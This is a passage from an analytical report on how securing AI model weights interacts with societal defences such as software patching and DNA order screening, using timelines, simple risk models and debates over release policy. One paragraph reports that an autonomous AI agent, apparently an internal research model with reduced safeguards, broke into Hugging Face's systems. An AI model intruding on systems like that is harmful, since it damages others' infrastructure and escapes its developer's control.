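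OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, provides better evidence of rediscovery. Its developers have seen several cases where AI tools identified a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably will too, which makes it more dangerous to leave a flaw unpatched for months.

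### From patch to installation

Anthropic's count ends when a maintainer releases a patch. The company warns that many users may not have installed it, and there seems to be no public figure for how many computers have the Glasswing fixes. A fix to open-source code often has to pass through another company before it reaches users. In November, for example, Microsoft listed more than 470 fixed flaws in the open-source packages it ships with its Azure Linux system.

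The last step can be slow for good reasons. Administrators test patches because a bad one can stop important systems, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Some patches also need a restart to take effect (Schell, 2026, *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*), and a hospital or factory can't restart its machines whenever it likes.

Attackers may not wait that long. Kelley (2026), in *Speeding Up Patching*, gives the timeline for a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites:

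- August: researchers report the flaws privately.
- 17 October: Amazon detects an attempt to exploit them.
- 20 October: the details leak, and more attempts follow about 12 hours later.
- 21 October: the PHP developers release patches.

None of the attempts that followed the leak managed to run the attackers' code. The patches arrived within roughly the usual 90 days, but even someone who installed them immediately would have been exposed for four days after the first known attempt.

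Organisations are trying to shorten this period. FIS, which supplies software to financial companies, has moved to monthly security patches (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH in November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, told Krebs on Security that roughly 40% of the flaws attackers exploited this year were in products such as operating systems and browsers, where continuous patching can work quickly. Another 44% were in network equipment and management systems, where he recommends other protections as well.

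Defenders don't need to install every patch equally fast. Security organisations have catalogued about 95,000 flaws this year, and CISA has listed only 217 of them as exploited. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched may therefore make the remaining danger look greater than it is. But these lists include only exploitation that someone has noticed, and cheaper AI attacks could make many neglected flaws worth exploiting.

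### Finding has sped up more than fixing

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for Lawfare, the AI and cybersecurity researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon (2026) accept that restricting access to a model gives defenders valuable time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. But AI has reduced the work of finding flaws more than the work of developing and testing patches. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that more new flaws will be found than people can fix, even if no single flaw is catastrophic.

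They compare restricted access to a lockdown during a pandemic. China's zero-Covid policy kept the disease largely under control for two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the best foreign ones and many vulnerable old people hadn't taken them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed. Similarly, a company could keep a dangerous model private for a year, and hospitals could be as exposed at the end as at the start.

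Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise three kinds of work during the delay:

- Triage decides who gets help first. They favour essential services such as water and electricity, and suppliers whose software many sectors share.
- Translation turns a model into a tool that suits a particular organisation. An American health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including simulated hospital networks where engineers can test it safely.
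- Distribution gets the tool into use. Many hospitals and utilities would need visiting engineers to install it, because they can't compete with banks for security staff.

The figures published since June support their main claim for open-source software, where reports of flaws have outnumbered patches by more than six to one. The claim is weaker for companies such as Microsoft and Mozilla, which have found and fixed flaws at a much higher rate. These companies have paid staff, control their own code and can send updates directly to users.

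Faster discovery has a limited effect on how long it takes to fix a flaw. Suppose it takes four months to find a flaw, one to check it, two to write a patch and five to install it, or 12 months in total. If AI makes discovery almost instant, the total falls to about eight months, and better discovery can't reduce it further. Halving the installation time as well would bring it down to about five and a half. These durations are assumed, but the same limit applies to any process with a slow final step.

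At the average pace since May, each extra month of delay gives open-source maintainers time to release about 100 more patches. If they worked twice as fast, they could release about 200. As long as there is a large backlog of dangerous flaws, faster patching therefore makes a delay more valuable, along with any weight security that protects it, so faster patching and weight security are complements. Once maintainers have fixed most of those flaws, another month adds less, and the two become substitutes.

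Money is available to speed up the work, though much of it may not address the shortage of people. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes $12.5 million in grants that AI and technology companies funded in March to help maintainers sort reports and fix the problems they describe. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in Claude usage credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for scanning and draft patches, but someone still has to decide whether a patch is safe to release.

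### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI reached a similar level almost immediately with GPT-5.5. But a second closed model doesn't end defenders' head start if its developer can also stop criminals from using it for hacking. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

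The estimates for open-weight models are similar. Ee and Kraprayoon use a catch-up lag of about eight months, so an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in December 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking ability points to October or November instead, although Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits suggest that the wait could be longer. Defenders have therefore probably had at least six months, and as of late November their head start may be nearly over.

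Many defenders had less time. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but it did not offer the successor model, Mythos 5, to business customers through Claude Security until 21 August. If the head start lasts eight months, those customers get about three and a half months of it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools.

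### A slower defence: screening DNA orders

Software companies can patch millions of computers without waiting for a new law. DNA suppliers can screen orders by comparing each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. But screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, because a determined buyer can go to any capable supplier that doesn't.

The method long predates current AI. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen voluntarily, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance the following year. By the consortium's own estimate, its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. The other 20% could include many small suppliers.

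Binding rules have taken much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The American health department extends its voluntary guidance to more products and buyers |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes a framework that makes recipients of federal research money buy from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025 |
| October 2024 | The British government publishes voluntary guidance |
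| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the American framework within 90 days |
| August 2025 | The deadline passes without a new version |
| December 2025 | The European Commission proposes binding duties for suppliers, which need approval from the European Parliament and member states |

Even the original American plan was gradual. It called for suppliers to check stretches of 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) at first and stretches of 50 by October 2026, two and a half years after the plan was published. It covered only buyers with federal funding. Fifteen years after the first guidance, the United States still had no law requiring every supplier to screen.

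Weight security can do little about this delay. Suppose one defence takes five years on average, another takes six months on average, and open models catch up in eight months. Under the constant-rate model used earlier, the first defence has a 12% chance of being ready in time and the second has a 74% chance, even if nobody can steal the weights. Lawmakers also didn't need access to a new model to start on DNA screening, so a short warning doesn't explain their slow progress.

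### Which defences can be ready in months

The times below are rough judgements based on this evidence. They run from the start of serious work until most of the intended users are protected.

| Defence | Likely time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for browsers and online services | Days to weeks | One company writes and delivers the fix |
| Patches for a company's own software | Weeks to months | Staff who can check and test |
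| Patches for volunteer-run software | Months, or longer where there is a backlog | A small number of maintainers |
| Multifactor authentication, activity logs, safer default settings | Months | Each organisation's staff and budget |
| Patched systems in hospitals and utilities | Months to years | Testing, downtime and old equipment |
| Replacement of flawed hardware | Years | Some equipment stays in service for decades |
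| DNA screening by nearly all suppliers | Years | Laws in many countries |

A head start of six to eight months is long enough for the defences in the first two rows of the table, and for the most important open-source projects if they have enough people. Work on the slowest defences has to begin years before the dangerous model exists. During a short delay, hospitals and utilities may benefit most from improving authentication, logging and default settings, because these also give some protection against flaws that nobody has found or patched yet.

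## How security and resilience directly help or hinder each other

The calculations so far have treated the theft rate and the deployment rate as independent, so slowing thieves didn't affect how fast defenders worked, and better defences didn't change how often anyone tried to steal a model. In practice, each protection can affect the other. A developer that keeps a model to itself may hold back people who would use it for defence. A fix to widely used software protects the developer's computers as well as a hospital's.

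### Restrictions that delay defenders more than attackers

A skilled attacker who can't use a restricted model may steal its weights, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or switch to a comparable foreign model. Switching is usually the only option for a small hospital or a volunteer programmer. Commey therefore argues that restricting a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

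He measures how long each group has an adequate substitute while the restriction lasts, and gives later years less weight. Let a be the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute by any route, and ρ the yearly discount rate. A group that gets its substitute at time T has discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ from then on. Averaging over all possible times gives

discounted access time = a / (ρ(a + ρ)).

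Commey's baseline assumes that attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, an average wait of just over a year, and defenders at 0.70 per year, an average wait of about 17 months. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. The restriction therefore gives attackers an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or just over two months. At any discount rate, the side that finds substitutes faster has the advantage. All of Commey's rates are illustrative.

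Sophisticated attackers' faster access to substitutes isn't enough reason for the developer to publish the model. After one year at these rates, they have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so publication would help a larger share of defenders. But it would also help opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't steal or distil a model but would misuse one that was easy to get. Almost all of them would still lack a substitute. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, it is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, and publication adds more to attackers' abilities even though they find substitutes four times as fast.

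Weight security reduces the attackers' advantage, because theft is one of their routes. If we assume that theft contributes 0.3 to their rate of 0.95, preventing all theft would lower the rate to 0.65 and put defenders ahead by about 0.05 discounted years.

### Commey's comparison of release policies

Commey also compared the overall benefits and harms of four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer decides who can use the model, usually through a hosted service that runs on its own computers.
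- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer later publishes the weights.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes immediately with few safeguards.

With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, and controlled access came third. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

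He then varied thirteen inputs together in 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy did best in each. He repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

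Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges and more than four times as large a share with the wide ones, even though the wide ranges reflect no new evidence. The percentages count combinations of assumptions, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right.

The amount of opportunistic misuse strongly affected how often controlled access was the best option. Within the main ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, reducing the share of combinations in which controlled access was best from 25.3% to 12.9%. The everyday benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, mattered at least as much as the speed of substitution. Commey varied the size of these benefits but always assumed that open release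 brought at least as much of them as controlled access.

Another fixed assumption matters more for weight security. Commey assumes that controlled access has less than a fifth of the defensive reach (the range of defenders who use the model) of open release. That may be realistic for a programme with a few dozen partners, but a developer can keep its weights secure and still offer a hosted model to far more defenders.

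### Secure weights and wide access

In a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send requests and receive answers. RAND assumes that most commercial models will work this way. Its measures for SL3 include software interfaces that let authorised users work with a model without easily copying it. The conflict with resilience therefore comes mainly from restricting who can use the model, which is a separate decision from securing the weights.

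The two decisions are harder to separate at the highest security levels. SL4 requires limits on how fast data can leave the system. Some of RAND's experts thought developers could impose these limits without much inconvenience to legitimate users, while others expected them to severely harm legitimate use. RAND also wrote in 2024 that developers needed more research before they could isolate models as SL5 requires and still serve customers. A developer that isolated a model this way could deny it to defenders as well as thieves.

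Defenders may also be unable to use hosted models for reasons unrelated to weight security. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later identified the main cause as an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence private.

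This is a single case, and nobody ran the same analysis with other models to see how much GLM-5.2 helped. The refusals came from safeguards against misuse, so the providers could have helped without loosening their weight security. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with separate workspaces and logs that are hard to alter. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model ready to run locally when the hosted ones refuse.

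Security and resilience conflict when defenders need the newest closed model on their own computers, because its developer has to give them copies of the weights, and each copy is another place to steal the model from. If an existing open-weight model is good enough for local use, keeping a copy ready doesn't weaken anyone's weight security. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights allow local defences and faster responses, and make defenders less dependent on central infrastructure. These are advantages of running a model locally, but they don't show how often defenders need the most capable model.

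Defenders can also benefit from a model without using it. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check flaws found with AI and pass them to government and critical infrastructure operators. Commey reports that it has started taking in and ranking findings, but its announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes them.

Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Hosting a model protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the provider, whether or not it delays attackers. A company may therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also publish a model too readily if doing so hurts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

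If a hostile state already has the weights, withholding the model from defenders does nothing to reduce that state's capability, although it may still stop other people from misusing the model. A developer that discovers a theft therefore has a stronger reason to give defenders wide hosted access, while continuing to protect the weights from everyone else.

### Defences that developers and society share

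AI developers use many of the same browsers, operating systems and programming tools as everyone else, so better software across society can make model weights harder to steal. RAND cites a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

The table groups RAND's 38 routes to theft. The last column is a rough judgement of how much improving software and hardware throughout society would help against each group.

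| Group of routes | Number | Example | Help from shared improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting unpatched software | Large |
| Flaws in access control | 4 | Breaking a login system's encryption | Large |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with a code library | Large for software, smaller for vendors' staff |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee | Partial |
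| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software | Partial |
| Isolated networks and eavesdropping | 3 | Reading signals that equipment leaks | Partial |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | Small |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | Small |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery | Small |

On this judgement, shared improvements would do little about 15 of the 38 routes. That count doesn't measure how often attackers use each route or how likely they are to succeed.

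Two incidents in 2026 show that attackers can reach AI developers through shared software. In May, attackers tampered with TanStack, a collection of open-source code that many companies use. According to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), the malicious code infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole some credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI replaced the certificates that show its apps are genuine, and Mac users had to update their apps. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had replaced its Mac certificates after an automated app-signing process downloaded a version of another library, Axios, that North Korean hackers had compromised.

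TanStack's maintainers said that the attacker had used their automated publishing system to steal the system's own access token, without stealing a password from anyone on their team. Closing that kind of gap would protect every organisation that installs the library, including AI developers. Fixes from Project Glasswing have the same benefit wherever developers use the affected software.

The public evidence doesn't show that either attack came close to model weights. It supports only the claim that shared software offers a way into a developer's systems. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, though this is the company's own account.

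Improvements to shared software can both speed up defence and slow theft. Suppose defences become ready at a rate of 0.5 a year and thefts succeed at a rate of 1 a year, with 0.6 of that through shared software and 0.4 through bribery and other routes. Under the earlier race formula, the chance that a defence is ready before a theft is 33%. If the improvements double the rate at which defences become ready, the chance rises to 50%. If they also halve the rate of theft through shared software, the total theft rate falls to 0.7 and the chance rises to 59%. All these inputs are assumed, and the gain would be smaller if thieves switched to bribery. Even if shared software were flawless, thefts through other routes would continue at a rate of 0.4 a year, so the developer would still need its own security.

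Shared software also creates a shared weakness. An attacker who finds a new flaw in a popular operating system might use it to steal a model and then to attack hospitals that run the same system. Suppose the software is in poor condition half the time, when the chance of theft is 10% and a theft would cause 150 units of damage. The rest of the time, the chance is 2% and the damage would be 50 units. Multiplying the average chance of 6% by the average damage of 100 gives an expected loss of 6 units, but the true figure is 8, because thefts are most likely when they do the most harm. Assessing security and resilience separately therefore understates the value of improving the shared software.

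### How attackers respond to better defences

A thief has less reason to steal a model that will soon be useless. Resilience might therefore reduce the number of attempted thefts, as well as the damage from those that succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines a similar effect. In its Stackelberg model, the defender first commits to an investment in better security, and the attacker sees it before deciding how much effort to spend looking for a way in.

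The defender can improve d, the rate at which it finds and fixes a flaw before the attacker uses it, and f, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. Let v be the attacker's gain for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, s the speed at which effort finds a flaw, and c the cost of a unit of effort.

A small effort gives the attacker a chance of roughly s/d per unit of effort of finding the flaw first. A break-in then lasts 1/f on average, so each unit of effort earns about v × s/(d × f). Additional effort earns less, so no attack is worth its cost when

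d × f ≥ v × s/c.

In their main numerical example, d and f both start at 1 and the product has to reach 4. The table applies their formulas to a defender that doubles one or both rates.

| | Chance of a break-in | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 0.50 |
| Faster discovery (d = 2) | 29% | 0.29 |
| Faster repair (f = 2) | 29% | 0.15 |
| Both | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the speed of discovery lowers the chance of a break-in by 21 percentage points on its own, but by 29 points if repair is already twice as fast. The two investments are complements on this measure because together they make attack unprofitable. But if harm grows with the time the system stays compromised, they are substitutes, because faster discovery prevents 0.21 units of compromised time on its own and only 0.15 after repair has improved.

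Deterrence may cost more than it is worth. When Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's costs to an eighth of their original value, the defender couldn't afford to make attacks unprofitable, but it could end them sooner. Its best plan left discovery unchanged and made repair 2.4 times as fast. The expected compromised time was 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a defender that could improve only discovery. When attack costs were a quarter of their original value, the defender paid to improve both, and when they reached 60%, deterring all attacks became the best choice.

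Better defences can also lead to more attacks. When defences are weak, an attacker may respond to faster discovery by searching harder to stay ahead, although its chance of success still falls. If a developer sees more attempts after improving its security, that doesn't mean the improvement failed.

The model applies only partly to stolen weights. Majumdar and Chavan study break-ins that end when the defender repairs the system, but nobody can undo the copying of a model. Society can still shorten how long some uses of the copy stay profitable. For example, if criminals want to use a stolen model to exploit software flaws, patching those flaws plays a similar role to repair. In that case, if d represents the developer's security and f represents society's resilience, the table suggests that the two together might deter a theft that neither would deter alone.

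Resilience is much less effective at deterring theft by states than by criminals. Suppose a criminal group expects to gain 9 units from cyberattacks with a stolen model and 1 from other uses, while a state expects 2 from cyberattacks and 8 from faster AI research. If resilience halves the gains from cyberattacks, the criminals' total falls from 10 to 5.5, but the state's falls only to 9. If an attempt costs 6 units, the criminals give up and the state continues. The attempt may also cost the state less than 6, because state hackers build tools once and reuse them against many targets, according to RAND.

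Resilience might make the newest models more attractive to steal. If defenders have fixed every flaw that older open-weight models can find, an attacker gains little from those models and may need a better one. Whether theft attempts rise or fall then depends on how well the defences also withstand the stolen model.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their inputs as illustrative and assume that attackers can see how much the defender has spent. Attackers in Commey's model have a similar incentive, since they put more effort into getting an AI model when it is worth more to them. But agreement between two theoretical models isn't evidence that real thieves behave this way. Testing that would require records of attempted thefts before and after defences improved, and companies rarely publish them.

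### When one protection weakens effort on the other

People sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, a response known as risk compensation. A developer might spend less on security because it believes hospitals and software makers have prepared for misuse, and a government might delay work on resilience because it believes the developer's weights are safe.

When security and resilience are substitutes, spending less on one can be sensible, but it becomes harmful when people cut back further than the other justifies. In the earlier example, planners wrongly estimated the damage from a theft at 20 units and so accepted a 5% chance of theft instead of 1%. If new defences had cut the damage only from 100 to 50, the expected loss would have been 2.5, compared with 1 before the defences improved.

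Companies may be less likely than governments to relax weight security as public defences improve. A developer doesn't bear most of the damage that a theft could cause to hospitals and the public, so reducing that damage hardly changes what the developer would lose. It still has commercial reasons to protect the weights. A developer is more likely to relax if regulators accept public defences as a justification for weaker security. Regulators would then need an accurate estimate of resilience.

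Özcan and colleagues come close to this concern when they write that preparedness for open models "must reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI. This is policy advice, not evidence of how often preparedness has displaced other precautions. Good evidence would compare what companies and governments spent on one protection before and after the other improved, and separate justified cuts from those caused by overconfidence. Without that comparison, the size of the effect on weight security is unknown.

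### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Strong security may encourage investment in racing by making a lead last longer. Suppose a lead is worth 10 units a month. If security is weak and a rival steals the model after two months, the lead is worth 20 units. If security is strong and the lead lasts a year, it is worth 120. A project that raises the chance of gaining the lead by 10 percentage points is therefore worth 2 units with weak security and 12 with strong security. If the project costs 5 units, it is worthwhile only with strong security.

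The argument is weaker if a developer has other reasons to build the model. A company can earn money from its customers even after a foreign government has stolen a copy. If that income adds 100 units to the value of winning, the same project is worth 12 units with weak security and 22 with strong security, so the company goes ahead either way. The risk of theft hasn't stopped developers from training frontier models, but they might spend more if their weights were safe.

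Theft can also increase the pressure to race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal a model could erase years of technological advantage and make the race worse, but it does not measure this effect. In the earlier example of two rivals, protecting the weights gave the leader a margin of 17 months instead of 5, which left it time to slow down.

These arguments apply to different stages of the race. Before anyone has a lead, security makes winning more valuable, which encourages both sides to invest. Once one side is ahead, security reduces the chance that the leader will suddenly lose its advantage, so the leader has less need to hurry. If strong security arrives only after a theft, both pressures to race may be present, because the leader's rival already has the model and the next lead is worth more to whoever wins it.

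A rival that can no longer steal models may also invest more in its own research. It could then catch up sooner, which would reduce the time that security gives defenders. Nobody has yet observed how rivals respond to a frontier developer whose weights are safe from leading states, so the size of these effects, and even which is larger, remains uncertain.

Racing affects some defences more than others. Suppose stronger security puts six more months between a model's completion and its theft, but the added competition brings the model forward by three months. Defenders who need the model to find software flaws gain six months. Those who started work from a forecast, for example on a vaccine stockpile, gain only three. If competition brought the model forward by nine months, the defenders working from a forecast would lose three months.

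## What happens if weight security is abandoned early

Resilience can replace weight security only once the defences exist. A developer that cut its security budget today, expecting patches and DNA screening to limit the damage from a theft, would be relying on work that other people haven't finished. The argument against doing this has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer that restores its security after a theft protects only its later models.
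2. Many defences take months or years to deploy.
3. The strongest weight security also takes years to build, so a developer that stops working on it can't get it back quickly.
4. If security goes first, attackers therefore get the capability while the defences are still unfinished.

The argument is about the order of the two changes, so someone can accept it and still expect resilience to eventually replace weight security for many models. It assumes that security would have delayed the attackers, which some people doubt.

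### An illustrative timeline

The following timeline uses assumed dates to estimate how much sooner attackers get a dangerous capability if security is abandoned early. Experts foresee the capability 12 months before any model has it, and defenders start work immediately. Month 0 is when a developer finishes the first model with the capability. If the developer has abandoned weight security, a thief steals the model at month 1. If it has kept its security, attackers have to wait until month 6, when others catch up and publish an equally capable model.

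| Time the defence takes | Ready at | Exposed period without security | Exposed period with security | Added by abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 0 | None | None | None |
| 15 months | Month 3 | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| 18 months | Month 6 | 5 months | None | 5 months |
| 30 months | Month 18 | 17 months | 12 months | 5 months |

Abandoning security adds five months of exposure for the 18-month defence, which would otherwise have been ready just in time. For the 30-month defence, it lengthens the exposure from 12 months to 17. It makes no difference to the 12-month defence, which is ready before there is anything to steal. The added exposure is at most five months, because others catch up at month 6 whatever the developer does.

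Those five months may matter more for the 18-month defence if a single attack could cause a catastrophe, because abandoning weight security early exposes society to a danger it would otherwise have avoided completely. With the 30-month defence, society faces a year of danger either way.

Abandonment also saves money, which could speed up the defences. Suppose the savings make the 30-month defence ready x months sooner. The exposed period is then 17 − x months, compared with 12 if the developer keeps its security. The two are equal when

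17 − x = 12, so x = 5.

The savings therefore have to cut the time the defence takes from 30 months to 25. If the developer moves the money only when it finishes the model, defenders would have to complete the remaining 18 months of work in 13. For the 18-month defence, they would have to complete the last six months of work in one month.

This break-even may be harder to meet than it looks. A thief gets all of a model's abilities at once, so the savings have to speed up several defences. If society needs a cyber defence and a biological defence that each take 30 months, and a month of exposure to either threat is equally harmful, the savings must bring the two forward by a total of ten months. Money also can't always speed up the work. DNA screening, for example, depends partly on lawmakers. And the savings belong to an AI company, so hospitals and software maintainers get them only if someone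 arranges the transfer.

But the break-even is lower if security is likely to fail. Let q be the chance that the developer's security holds until month 6, and suppose that a thief otherwise succeeds at month 1. Security then gives a slow defence an average of 5q more months, so moving the money is worthwhile if it speeds up the defence by more than that. The break-even is two months if security has a 40% chance of holding, and about two weeks if it has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks security is nearly hopeless can therefore reasonably favour abandoning it for a small improvement in resilience.

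### How long the strongest security takes to build

RAND expected parts of SL5 to take years, partly because developers need equipment that doesn't exist. RAND recommended creating something like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that lets people use a cryptographic key without copying it. The new device would do the same for a large AI model. SL5 also calls for strict limits on software suppliers, such as using only software that the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. Frontier developers use software from many sources, and any replacements they write may contain flaws that nobody has found because few people have used them.

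Work on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers still seems to be at an early stage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects to explore new ways of providing this protection, which it would have less need to do if it already knew how.

Stopping this work can leave a later model exposed, even if current models don't need the extra protection. In a hypothetical example, a developer needs 36 months to reach SL5 and expects to take just as long to finish a model that requires it. If the developer pauses its security work for a year to save money, it will reach SL5 no earlier than month 48, and the new model will have weaker protection for at least its first year. The delay could be longer if security staff leave during the pause.

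Some security measures are much easier to restore than others. A developer can take days to shorten the list of employees with access to the weights, but redesigning a data centre takes longer. A developer that has to save money would therefore take less risk by loosening access rules for an old model than by ending its research on secure hardware.

### The case for giving up on weight security

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomers" for people who think leading states will be able to steal AI systems whatever developers do, or that preventing theft would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he disagrees with them but considers their view reasonable. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government's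 personnel office. Israel and the United States used the Stuxnet cyberattack to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect it. Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and few companies can prepare for an attacker willing to spend that much.

Strict security also slows down the developer. If fewer employees can use the weights or discuss how a model works, fewer can help improve it. Brundage thinks a company couldn't accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Even if strict security slowed research by only a fifth, a year's work would take 15 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A three-month delay could therefore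 let a less secure competitor take the lead, and the most dangerous weights would then be easier to steal.

The theft may also have happened already. Brundage points out that the public might never learn of a hack at an AI company. If a state copied a model last year, the developer gains nothing from still guarding that model against the same state.

Even without a theft, an attacker may have another model that is good enough. Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether it built the model, stole it or downloaded a foreign one. Keeping the developer's model private then no longer limits that state. In his analysis, publishing the weights with safeguards is better than keeping them private if

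Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI.

Here Δb is the yearly gain in everyday benefits, Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year because they have the model, and Δm is the added yearly harm from opportunistic misuse. ΔI is the one-time loss from an irreversible release, and the discount rate ρ converts it to a yearly amount.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, Δb is 0.26, Δm is about 0.21 and the yearly loss from irreversibility is about 0.13. With these figures, the condition favours publishing if defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as common, defenders would have to prevent about 0.29 units. The existence of a substitute is therefore not enough to justify publication when many other people would misuse the model.

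Commey's condition also gives little support to leaving the weights poorly guarded. Weak security lets thieves take the model without giving defenders access to it, so Δh is zero and the main benefit is the money the developer saves.

The state's model must also be an adequate substitute on the particular task. Commey notes that a model may be able to replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a break-in on its own. A past theft is similarly limited because it gives the thief only the models that existed at the time.

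The other objections are harder to answer. If security can't stop leading states from stealing the weights and also makes the developer fall behind, spending more on it may do little against the attackers who matter most for the balance of power.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage accepts that protecting everything would cost too much, and suggests concentrating on the weights of the most capable models. He expects companies to lose many of their algorithmic secrets, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because the files are very large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and most researchers can use a model, and even fine-tune it, without a copy.

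A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and developers can limit how fast data leaves a data centre. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. Copying it out would take about 23 days. If the limit were 10 kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years. A busy commercial service has to send out a lot of text, so its limit can't be very low, and a thief might compress the file. But a slower transfer gives the developer more time to notice the theft.

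Brundage also gives examples of security that has worked. Governments have kept nuclear weapons ready for use while largely keeping them away from terrorists. Companies that issue website certificates routinely protect cryptographic keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a key fits on a small device, while a frontier model runs on many chips and engineers keep changing the software around it. These examples support Brundage's claim that strong weight security is possible, but they don't show how soon a developer could achieve it.

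Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one. This standard is less demanding than perfect security, but it rises with the cost of training. He expected the most expensive training runs to soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack, if they didn't already. If a state could build its own model for $2 billion or steal one for $1 billion, theft would save it money, so the developer's security would have to raise the cost of theft well above $2 billion.

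Brundage thinks companies can share much of the cost. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for better confidential computing, a technology that protects data even while a chip is processing it. When he wrote, soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, the available versions couldn't handle the largest commercial models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. He also wants public funding for secure interfaces that many developers could reuse. If these investments succeed, each company will have less to gain from abandoning security, because security will slow its research less.

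He concedes that companies' gradual improvements won't stop leading states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expects soon. His argument therefore supports starting work early, but it doesn't show that today's weights are safe. He also treats whether a particular model is worth protecting as a separate question from whether to develop the technology to protect any model. A developer could decide that an old model no longer needs strong security and still need that technology for the next one.

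### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

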